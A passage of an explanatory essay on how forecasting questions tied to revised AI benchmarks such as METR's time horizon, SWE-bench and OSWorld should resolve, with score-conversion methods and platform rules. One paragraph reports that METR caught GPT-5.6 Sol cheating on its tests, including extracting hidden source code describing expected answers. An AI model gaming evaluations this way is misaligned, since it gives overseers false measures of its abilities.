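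A revision can also change which models set records. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max held the record on the original version with 173 minutes, ahead of GPT-5's 138. The revision raised GPT-5 to 214 minutes, above Codex-Max's original score. METR measured Codex-Max on the new tasks a few days later, and until then a resolver would not have known whether to include it in the line of record-setting models.

### The harder tasks of November 2026

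Version 1.1 soon became too easy. METR (2026) called it nearly saturated in its progress report for February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating made the figures still harder to use. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting faults in the test more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so the same model could get quite different scores on the same tasks.

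*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's results for public models on new, harder tasks. Some of these should take people far longer than the tasks in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but did less well on open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

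A horizon measured on the new tasks can't simply be added to the end of the old series. Suppose the horizon kept doubling every four months, about the rate version 1.1 gives for models since 2023. It would rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 57 hours nine months later. It would reach only about 25 hours if it started from 5.3, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. A result of 25 hours on the new tasks could mean that they are harder than old tasks of the same length, or that the old estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high.

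In January, Cotra expected a horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026. In March she decided that this was far too low and guessed more than 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's existing suite. A result of 25 hours on the new tasks would make the January forecast look very good, but if those tasks are harder than existing ones of the same length, the March forecast could still be right for tasks like the existing ones. She also doubted that METR could create enough new tasks similar to the existing ones to find out.

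### Are the new tasks a "clear successor"?

The successor clause requires new tasks to be about as difficult as old tasks of the same length. It still allows METR to add longer tasks, which will usually be harder, and doing so is a reasonable way to measure stronger models. The tasks with checkable answers may meet the same-length requirement. The case for the open-ended tasks is weaker, because METR's earlier suite consisted of tasks with clear criteria that a program could grade.

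It is hard to show that the old and new suites are comparably difficult on long tasks, where it matters most. The old suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, so there is nothing to compare the longest new tasks with. Average difficulty across all lengths would be a poor substitute. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI hardly increases between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Two suites could be similarly difficult on short tasks and still give different horizons for the models that now set records.

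The most direct check is linking, which means running the past year's record-setting models on both suites. If their horizons agree within the margin of error, the new tasks with checkable answers meet the clause. Lifland would still need to use the new suite for every model on the line. If testers in the example above had measured the first two models on the old tasks and the last two on new ones that gave horizons 20% too short, the doubling time would again be 4.6 months instead of 4.0.

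Even a small difference between the suites could decide the Manifold market. A trader calculated that if METR published no more measurements after Opus 4.6, the existing figures would give a doubling time of 3.7 months. That is in the 3.5–4 range, which traders gave a 17% chance in March, but only about 6% above the bottom of it. METR has since added more models. A late measurement could also decide the outcome, because the rules let Lifland include models released in 2026 but tested after the end of the year.

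If he rejects the new tasks, he has to use version 1.1, which METR considers unreliable for the strongest models. It is therefore more practical to read the clause as allowing the new tasks, provided he can use METR's results to put all the models on one scale.

### RE-Bench: five tasks out of seven

RE-Bench, another METR test, supplies some of the tasks for the time horizon but also has its own score. An agent receives working code for each of seven machine-learning problems and tries to improve the code's performance. On each problem, the starting code scores 0, a solution by human experts scores 1, and an agent that beats the experts' solution scores above 1. The final score is the average over the seven problems.

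In its survey for 2025, AI Digest asked forecasters for the best score by the end of that year and specified the original seven tasks. The median forecast was 1.1 and the question resolved at 1.13, but Epoch AI notes that the 1.13 came from running Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro's average of 1.13 over five tasks is a total of 5.65 points. If it had made no improvement on the other two, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. The survey's background information gave each task a different maximum, from 1.25 to 2.53, so the average could have been as high as 1.53 if the missing tasks were the two with the highest maximums. To match the median forecast of 1.1, the model would have needed about 1.03 on each missing task, slightly better than the human experts. With 0.61 on each, the best model's overall average at the end of 2024, it would have averaged 0.98.

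The result could also have been too low, since Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The question named the right set of tasks, but the resolver did not have scores on all seven tasks for the year's best models.

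## Which version should the threshold apply to

A threshold should normally apply to the version of the benchmark that existed when the question opened, because that is the one forecasters could study. The main exception is when nobody runs that version any more. Question writers can plan for this by naming a fallback before anyone forecasts.

A good rule for choosing the version follows the wording of the question, matches what people believed they were forecasting, keeps the question about the ability it was meant to track, and gives the resolver an answer without a judgement call. These aims can conflict. If maintainers repair a faulty test of office work, the repaired test probably measures office work better, but forecasters based their predictions on the faulty one.

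### The rules in use

A pinning clause does well on wording and forecasters' beliefs, since anyone can inspect the version it names. Manifold's market on Claude Sonnet 5, for example, limited the question to SWE-bench Verified "as it exists at market creation". The resolver has little to decide as long as somebody publishes a score on that version. Pinning is weaker on ability, because it keeps the test's faults and any questions whose answers models have memorised.

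Other questions follow the benchmark as it changes. Manifold's market on METR's doubling time switches to a new set of tasks if the new set is a "clear successor with comparable difficulty". If the difficulty is comparable, this keeps the question close to what forecasters had in mind and gives the resolver current scores. But someone has to judge whether the difficulty is comparable, and in this market that person is Eli Lifland.

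Manifold's rules for its market on whether anyone would claim the ARC Grand Prize before 2027 accept a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 "or an officially designated successor". This wording is easier to apply because the maintainers decide what the successor is, but it doesn't ensure that the successor is equally difficult.

The creator of a Manifold market about a 50% score on SWE-bench proposed switching to Verified unless a majority of traders objected. A vote can show what traders thought the question meant, but only while they don't know which version favours them. Once a model has passed the threshold on just one version, traders can vote for the version that pays them, and the result depends on how many hold YES shares and how many hold NO.

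Editing the question early avoids that problem. Somebody added "[Edit: Verified version]" to the title of Metaculus' question about a 75% score on SWE-bench, probably within weeks of its opening. The resolver therefore did not have to choose a version, but a later edit would have been less fair to people who had already forecast.

A resolver can also convert the threshold, using the new test but adjusting the required score to match the old difficulty. Lifland considered something similar for the 2025 survey's OSWorld question, when he planned to estimate the best score on the original test. Conversion takes account of both what forecasters believed and the ability being measured, but the resolver needs data and has to choose a method. If no other rule gives a defensible answer, the resolver can annul the question.

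### What the platforms' own rules say

Metaculus permits edits to open questions, but its *Question writing and submission guidelines* call them "highly discouraged" and say that editors typically note them in the question and its comments. According to Metaculus' general FAQ, a clarification is most appropriate when the question has not been open for long, when its criteria conflict, or when the clarification adds missing detail without changing the meaning much. Naming the version therefore fits this policy well in a question's first week, but not in its last week if one version would give Yes and the other No.

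Metaculus also has a default for questions that name a source. Under its checklist for approving questions, such a question is about the "true answer" unless the author stresses otherwise. For example, a question about whether 2021 was the hottest year "according to NASA" is about the temperature itself, so another good temperature record could settle it. This default helps when two testers report different scores for a model on the same benchmark, but it helps less with a choice between versions, because a model has a true SWE-bench score only for a particular set of tasks.

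The policy does favour some repairs. In the DeskTest example, the old grader rejected correct answers on ten of the 100 tasks. The repaired grader gives a more accurate count if the question is about how many tasks the model completed, but the old grader's result stands if the question is about the score DeskTest reported.

Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says that later revisions to data, such as GDP figures, do not affect a resolution unless the question says otherwise. Under that rule, METR's later upward revision of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon could not change the answer to a question about reaching five hours in 2025. The rule is less useful for a model released after the benchmark is revised, since its first published score may be on the new version.

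The site also makes an exception for plain errors that would affect the outcome. It once contacted the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization about figures for Pakistan that were a thousand times too high, and the organisation corrected them. A grader that rejects correct answers might count as a plain error, so this policy could support either answer on DeskTest.

On Manifold, the creator's view usually prevails. Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify their criteria when events make the original ones unworkable, and should not exploit technicalities in their own markets. If a creator's resolution is defensible, "even if poorly", Manifold instructs moderators to comment but leave it in place. If the creator can't be reached and the criteria are unclear, three moderators must agree on an interpretation or resolve the market N/A.

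Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade real-money contracts on future events, gives itself more power. Under its January 2025 rulebook, if a contract's source "undergoes significant modifications", Kalshi may choose a new source and change the contract's terms after trading has begun. The new source must be objective and verifiable, and Kalshi must announce the change on its website. A committee can also review an outcome before payment. It must decide within 24 hours, and its decision is final.

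Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* contract shows why those powers might matter. It pays according to which company has the top model by average coding score on LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers periodically replace its questions. Kalshi uses the ranking shown on the website at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date and ignores later revisions. The contract doesn't specify a LiveBench release, so if LiveBench changed its coding tasks the day before, the new ranking would count unless Kalshi intervened.

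Polymarket, another real-money prediction market, lets anyone propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750. Polymarket's *Resolution* says others then have two hours to dispute it. If someone also disputes a second proposal, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. Polymarket can add context to the rules during trading, but it "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". Traders could still argue about whether a SWE-bench question was meant to follow the original tasks or to measure programming ability.

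Editing a title, as happened on Metaculus, would not settle that argument on Polymarket. Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* says the full description decides the outcome, even if someone edits the title.

Forecasters have good reason to ask about versions early. Metaculus requires stronger evidence for a complaint about unclear criteria after a question closes if nobody raised the problem while it was open.

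### Pinning or following

The best argument for pinning is that people can only forecast with the information they have. In early 2024, someone predicting the best SWE-bench score could read the tasks, check the leaderboard and estimate how fast scores would rise, but couldn't study Verified, which OpenAI released that August. If the outcome depends on a later version, forecasters also have to guess which tasks the maintainers will remove.

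The main objection to pinning a version is that it may have no recent scores. After XLANG Lab replaced OSWorld's tasks, few people had reason to run the old ones. A resolver could test an agent on the old tasks, but there are hundreds of them, and Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

A score from a neglected leaderboard, such as the 29.38% that settled romeodean's 2024 question, may also be too low. Supporters of pinning can answer that a fallback takes only a sentence or two to write. That is a good answer for new questions, but it doesn't help with old ones written without a fallback.

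The best argument for following a successor is that most people want to know how well AI can use a computer, and the benchmark's 369 tasks are just a convenient way to measure that. When maintainers repair a grader that rejects correct work, the new version usually measures the ability better. It is also the version that developers will run.

A successor test may be much harder than the original. *OSWorld2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task on the new test, compared with about 30 on the old one. A tool call is a single request to use software, such as a mouse click or a command. Moving a 60% threshold from OSWorld-Verified to the new test would have changed a clear Yes to a clear No.

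A question can deal with this by requiring comparable difficulty, provided that it defines "comparable". A writer could require at least three models to have run on both versions, with no score differing by more than three points. OSWorld-Verified would fail that test because Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about eight points, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 would fail because some scores moved by as much as 12. A vague clause might let a resolver accept both, even though shifts of that size can decide a close question.

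*Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, contrasts detailed rules written in advance with broad principles and a procedure for settling the details later. Pinning is a detailed rule, while a "clear successor" clause with a named judge is closer to a principle. A detailed rule is practical for a question that lasts a year, because the writer can foresee most of the likely changes. But the Metaculus question about 75% on SWE-bench was due to close at the end of 2060, and nobody could list in advance all the versions that might appear by then.

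The table applies four of the rules to the main cases:

| Rule | SWE-bench: did AI pass 50% in 2024? | OSWorld: did AI reach 70% in 2025? | ARC-AGI: when did AI reach 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version at opening | No | Uncertain, because the best system had no known score | December 2024 |
| Successor of comparable difficulty | No | Depends on the meaning of "comparable" | December 2024 |
| Any official successor | Yes | Yes | April 2026 |
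| Converted threshold | Probably no | Probably no, but close | December 2024 |

The ARC-AGI column is for a question that was still unresolved when ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. In the SWE-bench column, Verified counts as an official successor because OpenAI announced it as one, but it doesn't count as comparable because it was much easier.

Applying the threshold to any official successor made it easier to reach on SWE-bench but much harder on ARC-AGI. So a forecaster who expects a benchmark to change can't assume that the change will favour Yes or No.

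### Converting a threshold

The first step in linking is to run the same models on both versions under the same conditions. Suppose five models have these scores on DeskTest and on a harder successor:

| Model | DeskTest | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4% |
| B | 40% | 8% |
| C | 50% | 14% |
| D | 60% | 24% |
| E | 70% | 50% |

The question's threshold is 60% on DeskTest. The simplest conversion is a mean shift. The models average 50% on DeskTest and 20% on the successor, so the shift is −30 points and the threshold becomes 30%. This assumes that every model loses the same number of points, which can't be true over the whole scale, because a score of 20% on DeskTest would convert to −10%.

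A fitted line also takes account of how widely the scores are spread. If x̄ and ȳ are the average scores on the old and new tests, and sₓ and s_y are their standard deviations, then a score of x on the old test converts to

y = ȳ + (s_y / sₓ) × (x − x̄).

Here the ratio of the standard deviations is 1.16, so 60% converts to 20 + 1.16 × (60 − 50), or about 31.6%.

An ordinary regression that predicts new scores from old ones would convert an old score of 60% to a new score of 30.8%. But a regression that predicts old scores from new ones would convert 30.8% back to 58.6%. The formula above gives the same match in both directions.

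The third method matches scores by rank. A score of 60% is the second-highest on DeskTest, and the second-highest score on the successor is 24%, so the threshold becomes 24%. If a threshold falls between two models' scores, the resolver can interpolate. This method handles uneven gaps between scores, but with five models the result depends heavily on each one.

The choice of method can change how the question resolves. A new model that scored 28% on the successor would pass if the resolver matched ranks but fail under either of the other methods. Matching ranks gives the most sensible threshold in this example. Model D scored exactly 60% on DeskTest and 24% on the successor, so any threshold above 24% would fail a model that met the original threshold.

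Exam boards do similar calculations, called equating, when they use different versions of an exam, so that students with an easier version don't have an advantage. In 2000 Neil Dorans and Paul Holland, two researchers in educational measurement, listed five requirements for equating. Both tests should measure the same ability, and they should be equally reliable. The conversion should be the same in both directions. A test taker should have no reason to prefer either version. The conversion should also not depend on which group of test takers supplies the data.

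Pairs of AI benchmarks often fail at least one of these requirements. ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency in games, while ARC-AGI-2 counts solved puzzles, so they don't measure quite the same ability. A 50-task subset is less reliable than a 500-task test. A model that can't process images would do better on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam than on HLE-Diamond, where image questions count against it.

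Linking tests that don't meet all the requirements is still possible, but the result is only a rough guide. American universities use tables of linked scores to compare applicants' results on two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Those tables draw on large numbers of students, but a resolver may have only a few AI models, some from the same company.

The revision of OSWorld shows how a conversion can fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose by about eight points, from 28% to 36%, while that of OpenAI's agent fell by about seven, from 38% to 31%. Adding the mean shift of 0.5 points to each old score would miss the new score by 7.5 points in both cases. Matching scores by rank would convert OpenAI's 38% to Claude's 36%, but OpenAI's agent scored 31% on the revised test.

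The results are even less stable for higher scores. With only these two agents, the fitted-line formula converts *AI 2027*'s forecast of 65% to 49.5%. Adding GTA1, which rose from about 45% to 53%, raises that to about 78%. Using the mean shift instead gives 65.5% with two agents and 68% with three. None of these agents scored near 65% on the original, so the data can't show which figure is closest.

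Different step limits explain part of the seven-point fall, but even with equal limits OpenAI's agent lost points while Claude gained them. The conversion therefore depends on which agents supply the data, which violates the last of Dorans and Holland's requirements. One possible reason, given in Epoch AI's review, is that OSWorld scores can differ because of changes to the test, skill with typed commands or the ability to interpret ambiguous instructions, as well as skill with a graphical interface.

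Sometimes a resolver can avoid converting scores between versions by comparing models only on the tasks that didn't change. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of 89 tasks, which leaves 61 for a direct comparison. Those 61 may be easier or harder than the full set, so a model's score on them can't simply replace its full score. But they can show whether a new model is better than an older one whose full score is known.

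Conversion is most useful when the converted score is far from the threshold. The estimate of 30–43% for the best system on the full SWE-bench in 2024 could be several points too low, and the true score would still be below 50%. The estimate of about 65% for the best system on the original OSWorld is too uncertain to settle a question with a threshold of 70%.

### When to annul

The clearest annulment among these cases involved a risk rating rather than a benchmark. The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the risk that its models could persuade people. OpenAI's safety framework rated four areas of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and persuasion was at medium. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was a 40% chance of a rise to high. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and the organisers resolved the question N/A. The questions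 about the other three areas all resolved Yes.

A literal reading supported No, since OpenAI had not raised the rating by the deadline. But forecasters had presumably assumed that OpenAI would keep rating persuasion all year. After April, a No would have reflected a change to the framework rather than anything about the models. Tying the question to the old framework would not have helped either, because OpenAI was no longer using it to issue ratings.

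A question about a revised benchmark should be annulled if the versions give different answers and neither the question's wording nor its history gives a reason to prefer one of them. It may also need to be annulled if the right version is clear but nobody can find or estimate the score. If every plausible version gives the same answer, there is no need to annul. For example, the answer to the ARC Grand Prize question for 2025 was No on both sets of puzzles.

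Annulment has drawbacks even when it is fair. It throws away good forecasts along with bad ones, and it can hurt people who trade in several markets. Someone might buy Yes in one market and No in a similar one, expecting the bets to offset each other. If only one market is annulled, the trader still holds the other bet with nothing to offset it.

A poorly designed annulment rule can distort the forecasts too. Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment, but a benchmark question can also be left with only No and annulment. Suppose a resolver answers No if no model passes on either version, but annuls if a model passes only on the new one. If nobody runs the old version, the question can never resolve Yes. Forecasters who understand this should give Yes a probability close to zero, however fast they expect AI to improve.

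Platforms also differ in how they treat unresolved questions. One Polymarket question asked whether DOGE, a US government cost-cutting programme, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The website named as its source changed its data after trading began, and the market resolved 50–50. Polymarket Guide describes this as a refund of all losses, but under Polymarket's rules each share pays $0.50. Someone who paid $0.80 for a share loses $0.30, and someone who paid $0.20 gains $0.30. A true annulment, like an N/A on Manifold, returns everyone's stake.

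### Forecasting when the version is uncertain

A forecaster who doesn't know which version will count can estimate the chance of Yes on each version and weight it by the chance that the resolver will use that version:

**P(Yes) = sum over versions of P(version applies) × P(threshold met on that version).**

Suppose DeskTest's maintainers have announced repairs but have not yet regraded any models. A forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of reaching 60% on the original test and a 60% chance on the repaired one. The forecaster also thinks there is a 60% chance that the resolver will use the original, a 20% chance of the repaired test and a 20% chance of annulment. The chance of a Yes resolution is

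0.60 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15, or 15%.

Metaculus doesn't score annulled questions, so the best forecast there is the chance of Yes if the question is not annulled, which is 0.15/0.80, or about 19%. This is also a fair price on Manifold, where an N/A resolution returns the traders' mana. On Polymarket, a 50–50 resolution would pay $0.50 per share, so a Yes share would be worth 0.15 × $1 + 0.20 × $0.50 = $0.25.

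Forecasters who ignore the choice of version can lose many points. On Metaculus' Baseline score, someone who considered only the original test and forecast 5% would score −332 if the question resolved Yes, while a forecast of 19% would score −140. If the question resolved No, the scores would be +93 and +70. The more cautious forecast therefore scores 192 points higher if the question resolves Yes and 23 points lower if it resolves No.

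The second probability in each product should assume that the version applies. A resolver may be more likely to switch to a repaired test when strong models have high published scores on it and nobody has run the original. The forecaster should then put AI's chance of passing the repaired test, given that it applies, above 60%. Asking the resolver which version applies can remove much of this uncertainty. In the example, a clear answer would move the forecast from 19% to either 5% or 60%.

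### A model clause

A question writer can prevent most of these disputes by naming the release, the number of tasks, the graders, the deadline and a fallback. For a question about whether AI would reach 70% on OSWorld in 2025, the clause could read:

> This question uses the 369 OSWorld tasks and their graders as they stood in the public code on 30 November 2024. It resolves Yes if any AI system has a published score of at least 70% on them by 31 December 2025. Testers may leave out the eight Google Drive tasks. The maintainers may release a corrected version that keeps at least 90% of the tasks, edited or not. The question uses that version only if its top-scoring system has no published score on the 2024 release by the deadline. Other subsets and new sets of tasks do not count. If neither version has a published score from 2025, the question resolves N/A.

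Agent S had the best score of 2025, 72.6%, almost certainly on the revised OSWorld, which still had 369 tasks. Agent S had no known score on the original, so under the clause the revised version would apply and the question would resolve Yes. If someone had also published a score of 65% for Agent S on the original, the original would apply and the question would resolve No, assuming no other system had reached 70% on it.

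The fallback depends on the top-scoring system because otherwise a trader could keep the original version in force by running a weak model on it. It also needs no conversion. The drawback is that the revised test may be easier, but forecasters would know from the start that a switch was possible and could allow for it.

The clause can't freeze the live websites that some OSWorld tasks use, and it sets no limit on steps or attempts. A writer who cares about those limits should add them.

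Some markets already specify scoring settings. Chatbot Arena, also called LM Arena, rates models by having people vote on pairs of answers. Its "style control" setting adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting. Robinhood's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena* uses the ratings without that adjustment. Accrue lists a market with the same setting, *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31*, which stays open if the leaderboard is temporarily unavailable and resolves No if the leaderboard disappears permanently. This rule is easy to apply, but it means traders must predict whether the website will survive as well as how good the models will be.

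On Metaculus, a clause about versions belongs in the resolution criteria because Metaculus normally uses only those criteria to resolve a question. If the background section conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take priority.
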